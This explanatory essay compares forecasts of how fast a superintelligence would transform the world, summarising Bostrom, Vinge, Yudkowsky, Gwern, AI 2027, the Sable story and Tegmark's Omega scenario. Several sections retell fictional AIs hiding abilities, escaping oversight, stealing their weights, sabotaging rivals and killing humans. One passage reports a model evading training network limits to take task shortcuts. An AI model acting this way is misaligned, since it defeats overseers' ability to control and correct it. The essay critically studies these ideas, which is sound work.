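# The first hours, days and years after a superintelligent AI is switched on

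## What is a superintelligence, and what would count as switching one on?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outdo humans at almost every kind of mental work. Nobody has built one, though several large companies hope to. Among people who expect them to succeed, some foresee a world transformed within hours of the machine's first run, while others foresee decades of gradual adjustment. Much of this disagreement is about technology and economics. Some of it is about words, because "superintelligence" can mean a machine that beats one clever person or one that beats a whole research field, and "switching on" can refer to any of several dates, months apart.

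### AGI and superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, offers loose but usable definitions. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Existing models already beat people at many tasks and fail at others, so the first system to reach the median on most tasks will be far above it on some. The paper defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are superhuman but don't qualify because each works in a single domain.

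Comparing a superintelligence with groups of people is awkward because people keep getting better tools. In the extreme case, humans could match any superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by comparing it with a group whose resources are fixed. The group has tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. A superintelligence has to beat such a group reliably, and to do so perhaps ten times faster or more.

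That test sets a minimum speed. A machine that barely passes does in a year what a specialised research field would do in ten, so if the work divides evenly, it does ten days of the field's work on its first day. That is a lot, but far short of remaking the world overnight. A superintelligence could be much faster, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

There is also no natural threshold for superintelligence. The DeepMind group draws on a theoretical measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Intelligence is a continuum on that scale, and real systems are better at some tasks than others, so experts could disagree about whether a new model was superintelligent.

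As of December 2026, AI is still short of AGI by this definition, though it is far beyond human level in some areas. Genewein and colleagues list recent feats including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the power of quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* presents the current versions of the company's strongest models.

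### What a digital mind can do that a brain cannot

Some reasons to expect machines to pass human level and keep improving come from their being software and have little to do with cleverness. Genewein and colleagues point to several advantages that grow as computers improve.

An AI's most obvious advantage over a person is speed. A current model can take in several books in seconds, and more hardware can speed up its thinking, either by running each step faster or by running many lines of thought at once. An AI can also have a far larger working memory than a person, and it can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running.

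Copying may matter more. A copy of a program includes everything the original has learned, so an operator could train one specialist, start a thousand copies in the morning and halt them at night without losing anything. Identical copies can also pool their experience by exchanging the numerical adjustments that make up their learning, whereas human colleagues have to put what they know into speech or writing.

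In its first hours, a superintelligence could already be running as millions of instances working in parallel, whereas a human genius starts as one infant. Genewein and colleagues count such a collective as one superintelligence. The number of instances that could run on the first day would depend mostly on how many chips the owner had.

Digital systems also have drawbacks. Analogue hardware could in principle use less energy than digital chips. Neil Lawrence, whose argument the DeepMind group discusses, thinks people form deep, compact models of the world because they can communicate so little information at a time, and that machines able to exchange far more may never need to. Training on human writing seems to give machines some of those abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether it gives them enough. Physics and the theory of computation also limit what any intelligence can do.

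Because these advantages grow with computing power, forecasters track effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. An algorithm becomes twice as efficient when it needs half the computation to reach the same score. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, which in principle is enough to replace every copy of an AI running today with more copies than there are people.

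Each of those factors is uncertain. Some estimates put the algorithmic gain at sixfold a year, which would double the product. A harder problem is that effective compute doesn't measure ability. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the one before, a tenfold yearly increase produces steady progress rather than an explosion.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's three speeds

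The British mathematician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats this passage as the source of the later idea of a singularity.

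The second step follows almost directly from the first, but the third needs further support. A machine that can design a better machine may still find each improvement harder than the last, in which case progress would slow to a crawl even without humans holding it back. Good also gave no durations, so his argument is equally compatible with an afternoon or a century between generations of machine.

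Good's machine has to outperform any one person, while the DeepMind definition requires outperforming tens of thousands of people working together. If Good was right, the intelligence explosion could begin with a machine well below DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence and lead to one that meets it. But large organisations design today's AI systems, and a machine that is better than any one of their engineers might still contribute less than all of them together.

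Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three classes by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Writers often use "hard takeoff" for one that lasts hours or days and comes with little or no warning.

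Bostrom reasoned about which to expect with a simple formula:

**rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the effort makes the system improve twice as fast, unless the remaining problems have also become twice as hard, in which case it improves at the same rate as before.

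Bostrom expected the top of the fraction to grow. Human-level AI would attract money and talent, and the system's own work would eventually account for most of its further improvement, a point he called "crossover". After that, each gain in intelligence would help the system improve itself faster. He thought the bottom of the fraction might hold steady or fall, since a project could buy more hardware, a new system could read the whole internet, or one missing insight could make the rest of the system work. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but didn't rule out a slow one.

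*Superintelligence 6* is not persuaded and illustrates the trouble with crossover using Google as an example. Suppose the company makes web search 10% faster. If its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives faster by a factor of 1.0005. Google would need to supply most of what its own staff depend on before this feedback mattered much. For an AI project, too, the effect depends on how much of its own input it produces. The formula is true by definition, so it cannot be used to predict anything until somebody measures both the numerator and the denominator.

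A second objection, from the discussion beneath the same summary, is that an AI able to read at enormous speed would probably have read most of the internet before it reached human level. This objection has held up well, since developers now train models on internet text from the start. Their spending on chips has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so two of Bostrom's reserves are in heavy use before AGI arrives. The missing insight and the feedback loop remain possible, and the case for a fast takeoff now rests mostly on them.

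### When is it on?

Developers build large models in stages and can run them at nearly every stage, so a superintelligence may not be finished when it is first switched on.

The "activation" of a superintelligence, meaning the start of its operation, could be any of several moments in its development. During pretraining, computers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting text. Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces whatever earned a good score. Along the way, engineers save snapshots, also called checkpoints, each of which is a working model. If a snapshot looks good enough, staff start to use it. Selected outsiders may get access after that, and eventually the public.

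A company may start using a model internally weeks before any public release, and may never release it generally. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, early signs during training suggested the model was so capable that the company, for the first time, held a model back for a 24-hour review before wide internal use. During the review, only a small group could use it while staff ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally, largely because of its skill at hacking, and that selected organisations would use it to defend important software.

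Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, after first thinking the class too dangerous to release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced two versions of one new model. Fable 5 had safeguards that diverted risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went only to vetted partners.

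Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
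|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff start to use an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces restricted access for partners | 42 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release | 105 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 for all users | 108 |
| 1 July | General access returns | 127 |

Fable 5 was a newer model than Mythos Preview, so the 105 days measure how long a class of capability took to go from internal use at the developer to public release. If that class had been superintelligent, a journalist's account of "the first month" after release would have described its fourth and fifth months of operation. A takeoff that Bostrom would call fast could have started and finished several times before the partners had access.

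The count could also begin before 24 February, because the model sometimes acted on the outside world before anyone had deployed it. Anthropic found that during reinforcement learning, the model occasionally got around network restrictions in its training environment, reached the internet and downloaded data that let it take shortcuts on its task. Attempts appeared in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only for its task.

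The 24-hour review found no sign of coherent hostile goals, and Anthropic let internal use go ahead, but the most worrying behaviour was discovered only during the weeks of monitored use that followed. Anthropic changed the training several times in response, so partners received a different version from the one its staff had started with in February.

For a superintelligence, a better starting point than the release date is the first time a capable enough snapshot of the model runs with tools that let it affect anything outside itself. On the evidence of Mythos Preview, that could happen partway through training, whereas with most products little happens before customers arrive.

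## Which scenarios have everything decided within hours or weeks?

Several well-known scenarios begin with a laboratory run that nobody regards as a launch and end a few days or weeks later with people no longer in control. Their writers meant some as forecasts and others as warnings or imaginative exercises. They argue for some of the steps and assume others for the sake of the plot.

### Vinge's hundred hours

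The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, forecast that people would create an intelligence greater than their own within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might be a computer, a large network, a person closely linked to a machine or a biologically improved human. Vinge expected it to create cleverer successors at shorter and shorter intervals, and thought that human rules might stop applying "in the blink of an eye". When he asked what would happen a month or two later, or a day or two later, he could offer only analogies such as the rise of humankind, because he believed the future beyond that point was unknowable.

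Vinge's argument for speed starts from evolution. Natural selection tests changes on living animals, whereas people can imagine the results of an action first, which he thought lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations much faster than a brain would gain a similar advantage over people. He also expected the software to be harder to get right than the hardware, so the first machine to wake up would probably run on computers considerably more powerful than a brain and have spare computing power from the start.

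Vinge illustrated the point with a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out within a few years. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the captors, and one of their days would last the prisoner about 2,700 years. But Vinge chose the million only as an example, and he considered speed alone a weak kind of superiority. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight in a thousand dog years. He considered the stronger kind of mind more important but gave no timescale for it.

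Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described a hard takeoff as one in which the whole transition takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and has no obvious precursors. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. His fictional example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's "Blood Music", a 1983 story in which the new intelligence arises in engineered cells. He compared the warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and suggested that the trigger might be an innocent experiment, a marketing coup or the climax of an arms race.

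Vinge meant the hundred hours as a warning, and he didn't derive the figure from anything. He found it hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, and hoped that people who used computers to extend their own minds could keep up with a softer one. He also thought the transition might never come, because the effectiveness of software may grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, in which case every tenfold increase in computing power would bring the same small improvement.

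The assumption that superintelligence would arrive without precursors has held up poorly. In 1993 Vinge imagined a startled researcher protesting that all the previous models had been catatonic, whereas today's models already outperform people at many tasks. A sudden jump is still possible, but it would start from a much higher level, with far more people watching.

### Yudkowsky's "flatline or FOOM"

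Vinge said little about why the jump would be so large. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to explain it in 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world as gradually as the Industrial Revolution had.

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with the difference between simple and compound interest. Someone who spends the income from a bond receives the same amount each year, so the total received grows as y = m·t. Someone who uses the income to buy more bonds has dy/dt = m·y, so the total grows exponentially, as y = e^(mt). Human researchers have already produced roughly exponential progress with brains that stayed the same. If each discovery also improved the researchers, Yudkowsky reasoned, it would be odd for progress to keep following the same curve.

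Eliezer Yudkowsky expected one of two outcomes once an AI can rewrite its own methods of thinking. Either its improvements soon stop leading to further improvements, or they build on each other and its abilities grow very rapidly, which he called "FOOM". He thought a gradual takeoff was unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

One reader pointed out that m can have any value in the compound-interest equation, and that no line separates fast growth from slow. Savings at 2% a year obey the equation too. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff if he couldn't calculate the course of one. He replied that you can estimate the size of the gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without predicting its exact path, and that human timescales are a similarly small target. The comparison is weaker because AI doesn't start at a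 random speed. As a commenter pointed out, people build it on computers that people make, so it starts at a human pace.

Besides recursion, Yudkowsky described several things that could suddenly speed up a slow-moving AI. The most concrete is a large gain in computing power. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it had already planned. It then acquires vastly more machines by taking over badly protected ones or renting them. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made the AI only ten times faster, he wrote, that would be quite a speed-up.

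It would also leave five years of work. Cutting that to days, as the scenario requires, is possible only if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, the way neutrons multiply in a large enough pile of uranium. Yudkowsky argued that a windfall could push an AI over that threshold, but he didn't show that it would.

He granted that a stupid algorithm gains almost nothing from more computing power, but pointed out that ancestral human brains grew about fivefold over five million years and that intelligence kept pace. A successful AI, he suggested, might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. The comparison is shaky because, as he acknowledged, evolution was also improving the brain's design over those five million years, whereas an AI that gains only hardware still has to find a better design.

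The other pushes are harder to quantify. A processor of the time performed about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so Yudkowsky suspected that the right software would unlock a lot of unused speed at once. He expected another jump when an AI understood its own field well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. Human and chimpanzee brains have broadly similar anatomy, and he took the gap between the two species as a hint that a few last changes can matter enormously. He called this only a light suggestion, since the two lines had plenty of time to diverge in complicated ways.

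This forecast was qualitative because Yudkowsky thought bottlenecks and lucky finds made the course of a takeoff impossible to calculate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts his 2008 estimate at a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point.

### Bostrom's four phases

A worked example by Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, shows how much the starting point matters. Let I be the AI's ability and c the steady effort of everyone else working on it, and suppose that the system becomes easier to improve in proportion to its ability. In suitable units, this gives:

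**dI/dt = I × (c + I)**

In Bostrom's model, the AI's ability doubles every 18 months while it contributes almost nothing to its own design. The crossover comes when the AI's contribution (I) equals the contribution from outside (c). Its ability then doubles in 7.5 months and reaches a thousand times its crossover level just under 18 months after the crossover. At 18 months, the equation goes to infinity.

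The same equation implies that the climb from a hundredfold to a thousandfold takes about a week. Measured from crossover, the takeoff lasts a year and a half, which is moderate by Bostrom's classification, but it would look fast to someone who first noticed the AI at a hundredfold. Bostrom gave the example purely as an illustration and expected physical limits to stop the curve well short of infinity.

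He thought takeoff could be much faster if a human-level AI could immediately draw on reserves such as spare computing power. In some cases, he wrote, its ability might double in seconds. He admitted that nothing like this has happened outside myth and religion, and that the reserves might be missing. If the first human-level AI ran on one personal computer, a million dollars could buy it thousands of times more computing power, but it might instead come from a large project that already used expensive supercomputers. Developers now build their strongest models on very large clusters of chips, so a gain like Yudkowsky's 10,000-fold one has become much harder to get.

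Bostrom's takeover scenario begins at that point. He assumes that a superintelligence has no peers and wants to seize power, and leaves the question of motive to his next chapter. The scenario has four phases.

| Phase | What happens | Time Bostrom gives |
|---|---|---|
| Before criticality | Researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, and at first they do most of the work | None |
| Self-improvement | The AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers, then acquires the other skills it needs | Minutes to days, if the takeoff is fast |
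| Covert preparation | The AI makes a plan, hides its abilities, escapes oversight if necessary and gathers resources | None |
| Open action | The AI drops its secrecy and attacks people, or destroys their habitat with vast building projects | Days or weeks to cover the Earth's surface |

Covert preparation has no stated duration, although this is when the AI has to start acting on the physical world. Bostrom thought that one willing human accomplice would probably be enough for this. He retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs biological molecules, has commercial laboratories make them and gets someone to combine them into tiny machines, which then build better machines. Some laboratories at the time advertised a turnaround of 72 hours. That is the only duration in the scenario, and it covers only the laboratory work. Nobody has yet achieved the molecular manufacturing that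 follows.

Much of the AI's success also follows from how Bostrom defines its abilities. He gives it "superpowers" in strategy, persuasion, hacking and other fields, and he counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI with such skills would win most contests in those fields, but the definition doesn't show that a takeoff would produce one.

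In a review excerpted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He wrote that Bostrom expects the gap between a superintelligence and people to be like the gap between people and mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between elephants and mice. Elephants have far larger brains than mice, but they haven't built a civilisation.

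Bostrom wrote that the details of his scenario were unknowable and meant only as illustration, and he warned in the preface that many points in the book were probably wrong. He still claimed that a concrete story sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since the superintelligence might find a faster route than any human author. But this holds only if the author's route would work at the stated speed.

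### Gwern's week

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern Branwen, 2022), a short story with headings that run from one second to one century, gives the timetable that Bostrom left out. Gwern offers it to "stretch your imagination" by picturing a hard takeoff that uses only known effects of neural networks and of making them larger.

A researcher at a fictional company starts a routine experiment, too small to fall under the reporting rules, and goes out for the evening. The system searches for better ways to learn while it practises on games, text and web pages. At three in the morning, after some luck with its design, it becomes able to think of itself as an agent in the world. It has read about a fictional AI called Clippy that seizes power to protect its own reward. It begins to suspect that it is Clippy, so it acts as Clippy would and copies itself onto the internet.

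Between Friday and Sunday the AI steals several hundred million dollars, rents computing power at $50 million an hour and takes control of about a billion devices. On Monday it stirs up quarrels online to distract the experts who might notice it. It also destroys a larger government AI that has raised the alarm, while that system's overseers are still double-checking the warning. On Tuesday it is training a much larger successor. People recognise the threat on Wednesday and shut down large parts of the internet on Thursday, the day the successor starts to run.

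By the second Friday the successor matches or beats the best human minds at almost everything, and it has plans for swarms of tiny machines that would consume humanity. In the one-month section, it launches the world's remaining missiles because it can't rule out rivals in other star systems. The sections for a year, a decade and a century are empty.

Some of the story's numbers are credible. The original experiment uses 4,096 chips for a day, and each chip is as powerful as at least eight ordinary devices. Gwern calculates that half a billion devices running for a week would provide about 100,000 times as much computation. He also doesn't assume that computation turns directly into intelligence. Ten times as much search might raise the chance of winning a game from 50% to about 75%.

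The story fits into a week only because the AI discovers a new method that cuts decades of training to days. Gwern concedes that with ordinary methods, the stolen devices would take so long to train the successor that people would shut them down first. Without the discovery, the story would end with very troublesome software but no superintelligence. The plot also needs a small experiment to make a leap that none of the much larger models in the same world has made.

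Claude Mythos Preview sometimes reached the internet during its training, a modest real counterpart to one part of the story. Getting out of a training environment is therefore more realistic than Gwern's readers might have thought in 2022. After getting out, the AI in the story would still need the money, the billion devices and the new training method.

### What the short clocks assume

In the classic version of the fast scenario, a small team with very little computing power goes from an unimpressive program to superintelligence in days, weeks or perhaps months. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, still finds much of this plausible, but reports that most AI safety researchers now place it somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already refuted. Faster takeoffs at large companies remain a live possibility, and they would need most of the same assumptions:

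- Large gains come without newly made hardware. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue for this from idle computers and inefficient software. Gwern's AI seizes existing devices and then needs its invented training method.
- The AI can act quickly on the physical world. Bostrom and Gwern get this speed from molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky's post is about ability alone, while Vinge's 1993 essay speaks of extraordinary developments within the next century.
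- It has no equal rival. Bostrom stipulates this in his takeover scenario, though he also argues that a takeoff lasting hours, days or weeks would probably finish before a competitor's began. Gwern includes a rival and has the AI destroy it on Monday.
- People cannot respond effectively. Vinge and Bostrom infer this mainly from the speed. In a fast takeoff, Bostrom thought, people would have time only for simple actions or ones they had planned in advance.

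The assumptions about rivals and human response depend heavily on the one about hardware, because competitors and governments gain months or years to act if a takeoff has to wait for new chips. Fast physical action is less essential to the AI's early success, since the AI might gain a commanding position through computers alone and take years to build anything. But during those years it would need people to keep its power stations and data centres running.

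## Which scenarios unfold over months or years?

In the slower scenarios, much of the delay comes from the AI's need for people. The software may improve within hours or weeks, but people still have to build factories, win elections and trust the AI with an army. Some of these scenarios end as badly as Gwern's. In others, humans stay in charge, but usually only a very small group of them.

### AI 2027

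The most detailed of these stories, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. It is based on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He and his colleagues aimed for accuracy, but warned that everything after 2026 was much less certain than what came before.

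The title *AI 2027* is easy to misread as a firm date. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been its forecasters' most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. The group has since moved its forecasts in both directions.

OpenBrain's strategy is to use AI to speed up AI research. The scenario measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier excludes progress from buying more chips, which the scenario treats as about half of the current total, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

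| Date | System | Copies and thinking speed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a strong coder that needs careful management | Not given | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top human research engineers | Not given | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human coder at 30 times the speed | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 250,000 copies | 10 |
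| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed | 50 |

Superintelligence follows in December if nobody slows down, nine months after the superhuman coder.

AI 2027 assumes that research progress grows more slowly than the amount of thinking behind it. In March, Agent-3 does as much coding as 1.5 million top programmers, but research goes only four times faster because experiments still need chips and the AI is still poor at judging which ones to run. By September, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Such a pace can't last long. If human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten years, a company making progress 100 times as fast would hit them in 18 to 37 days.

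The rise from 4 to 50 in six months accounts for most of the drama and is the hardest part to check. For each step, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need, then shortens that time to account for the expected help from AI. An error in either estimate moves every later date. AI 2027 spreads the climb over 2027 but says it could plausibly go five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

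Meanwhile China has stolen Agent-2, in an operation whose active part takes less than two hours. China's leading company, DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain's safety staff then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has picked up goals its makers didn't intend. It seems to be sabotaging research that might expose it. Somebody leaks the staff's memo about this to the press in October, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system. The story has two endings, one for each decision, and the committee votes 6–4 in both.

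### The race and the slowdown

In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. OpenBrain deploys 400,000 copies of Agent-5 in November. Agent-5 is an excellent adviser, so officials keep giving it more authority. Kokotajlo and colleagues call December 2027 probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. At that point the AI has not killed anyone, and the economy is booming.

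By the middle of 2028 the copies, thinking about 200 times faster than people, have lived through a century of their own history. Governments open special zones where AI directs the building of factories, and by the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, which people take for a peace settlement. In mid-2030 that successor decides that humans are in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

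In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to stop and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets Agent-4's copies share their thoughts and brings in dozens of outside researchers. It catches the copies contradicting one another and shuts the system down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read. This makes it much slower than Agent-4, with a multiplier of 20 rather than 70. The government also merges the other American laboratories into OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

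By January 2028 the researchers have an AI with the goals they intended. Safer-4, a superintelligence, arrives in April and runs as almost a million copies at 40 times human speed. The United States and China sign a treaty in July. Poverty and many diseases disappear over the next few years. Around 2030, a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years topples the Chinese government. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the president, controls the AIs.

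The slowdown ending delays superintelligence by only four months. In it, OpenBrain expects to build a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, about half a year before factories reach that rate in the race ending. The endings therefore differ because of the AI's goals much more than its speed. The hopeful ending depends on researchers finding, in about three months, a reliable way to give an AI the right goals, which nobody has done so far.

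### Closer rivals or a longer wait

Kokotajlo and colleagues stressed that neither ending was a recommendation. Their group, the AI Futures Project, later recommended a far longer delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's July 2026 essay calls for the United States and China to agree on a slowdown that each can verify, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both works, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Under the proposal, several companies in several countries would advance together and disclose everything except their model weights, so outsiders could check their work. Kokotajlo thinks governments probably won't listen.

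A company could hardly pause for safety work on its own. In Steven Veld's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, January 2026), OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which enter 2027 only one month behind it. In the original story, OpenBrain's American rivals were three to nine months behind. In that story's slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its two-month lead over DeepCent because of the safety work. With two more companies only a month behind, a pause of the same length would put OpenBrain behind all three unless someone made the others pause too.

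### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky defended much faster takeoffs in 2008 but has since co-written a scenario with a slower one. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells the story of Sable, an AI that a fictional company, Galvanic, sets to work overnight on hard mathematical problems, including the then-unproved Riemann hypothesis. Sable can remember what it learns, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words.

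Sable runs on 200,000 chips for 16 hours. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's calculation that Sable, at a hundred lists of numbers a second on each chip, processes more than a trillion lists in that time. If each list were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need 14,000 years to match that.

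In the scenario described in SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable's way of thinking changes so much within an hour that Galvanic's monitoring no longer recognises it. Sable concludes that it could achieve more without its restrictions and finds a way to influence its next round of training. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't, because that would attract attention. The engineers are pleased with the results and release Sable to corporate customers a few days later.

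After that first night, the story slows down. Sable steals its own weights and gains access to 2,000 chips, a hundredth of what it had overnight. It wants to become smarter, but it faces the same alignment problem as its makers, because further training might change its goals and it doesn't yet understand itself well enough to do the redesign by hand. So it spends two months collecting money and human helpers. Three months after that, its main worry is rival AIs, and it sabotages the companies building them.

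Sable then causes a pandemic that gives people cancer. Doctors need every available chip to run a version of Sable that designs treatments, and robots take over the work of the dead. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity has died. Sable understands its own workings only after three years, when it rewrites itself safely and becomes superintelligent. It then develops molecular factories in about a week, some of which can double in number every hour. Its growing industry makes the Earth uninhabitable.

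Most of the damage therefore happens before a superintelligence exists. The rapid self-improvement that Yudkowsky would once have called FOOM happens in a short period at the end, and by then nobody can resist.

*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that this pace was meant to give readers "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". The story could equally have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, then skipped from the first night to the last chapter. If Anyone Builds It cites the bombing of Hiroshima and the arrival of ChatGPT as examples of real leaps, but both mainly show how suddenly the public can find out about something. Years of work came before the bomb, and OpenAI had released several language models before ChatGPT.

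According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares claim only the ending of the Sable story as a forecast, not the details. They compare the contest to a game against the chess program Stockfish, in which you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict its moves. One difficulty with the comparison is that chess players start with equal pieces, while Sable starts with almost no resources and needs most of the three years to acquire them.

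Some of Sable's abilities don't exist yet, such as running as a single mind that grows stronger across thousands of machines. AI in Context dropped these abilities from a video version of the story. In the video, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, much like current models. AI in Context argues that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without them.

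### The Omega Team

In the physicist Max Tegmark's version, people deliberately keep the AI locked up. His 2017 book *Life 3.0* opens with the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company, and their AI, Prometheus. *The Last Invention of Man*, an excerpt published in the magazine Nautilus, describes the early hours in detail.

The Omegas start Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning. At first it is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but vastly faster. By ten it has redesigned itself for the first time. By two in the afternoon the fifth version has far exceeded their tests, and by nightfall they have it earning money on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each dollar they spend on computing brings in more than two, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day until the team is making a million dollars daily. On Sunday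 night they watch the first animated film Prometheus has made.

The following Friday, the Omegas open a streaming service. It earns $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three. News channels follow within a year. After about two years, the team has the best computer hardware in the world and starts using people's trust in its channels to change their politics. Country after country elects parties that the Omegas secretly support, and an alliance under their control slowly takes over the work of governments. Tegmark puts no date on this last stage.

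Prometheus could have moved faster, but the Omegas are afraid it will escape. They keep it off the internet, run its programs inside sealed software and refuse to give it robotic factories. Instead they hire scientists and engineers and give them reports written by Prometheus, pretending the reports come from colleagues at other sites. Progress in hardware then depends on how quickly people can learn and build. It takes years, though it is still much faster than ordinary research because Prometheus has already worked out the next steps.

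The Omega scenario also requires that nobody else has a comparable system and that no government works out what is happening, even while journalists speculate that the company has powerful AI. In 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its public release, so the Omegas would have to keep their secret very well.

In Tegmark's scenario, a small unelected group runs the world, and most voters think their lives are improving. According to Impett in *Prometheus Wired*, Tegmark insists that the AI, Prometheus, would eventually escape the group's control.

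### Christiano's slow takeoff

In all of these stories, one company pulls ahead before the world has had much time to get used to powerful AI. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the world would have plenty of time. He reasoned that people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as AGI itself. The world would therefore be changing very quickly before AGI existed.

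Under Christiano's proposed test, quoted by the research group AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if "there will be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before output first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore bring the fastest growth in history. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, while the world economy now grows at about 3%, a rate at which it doubles in a little over two decades.

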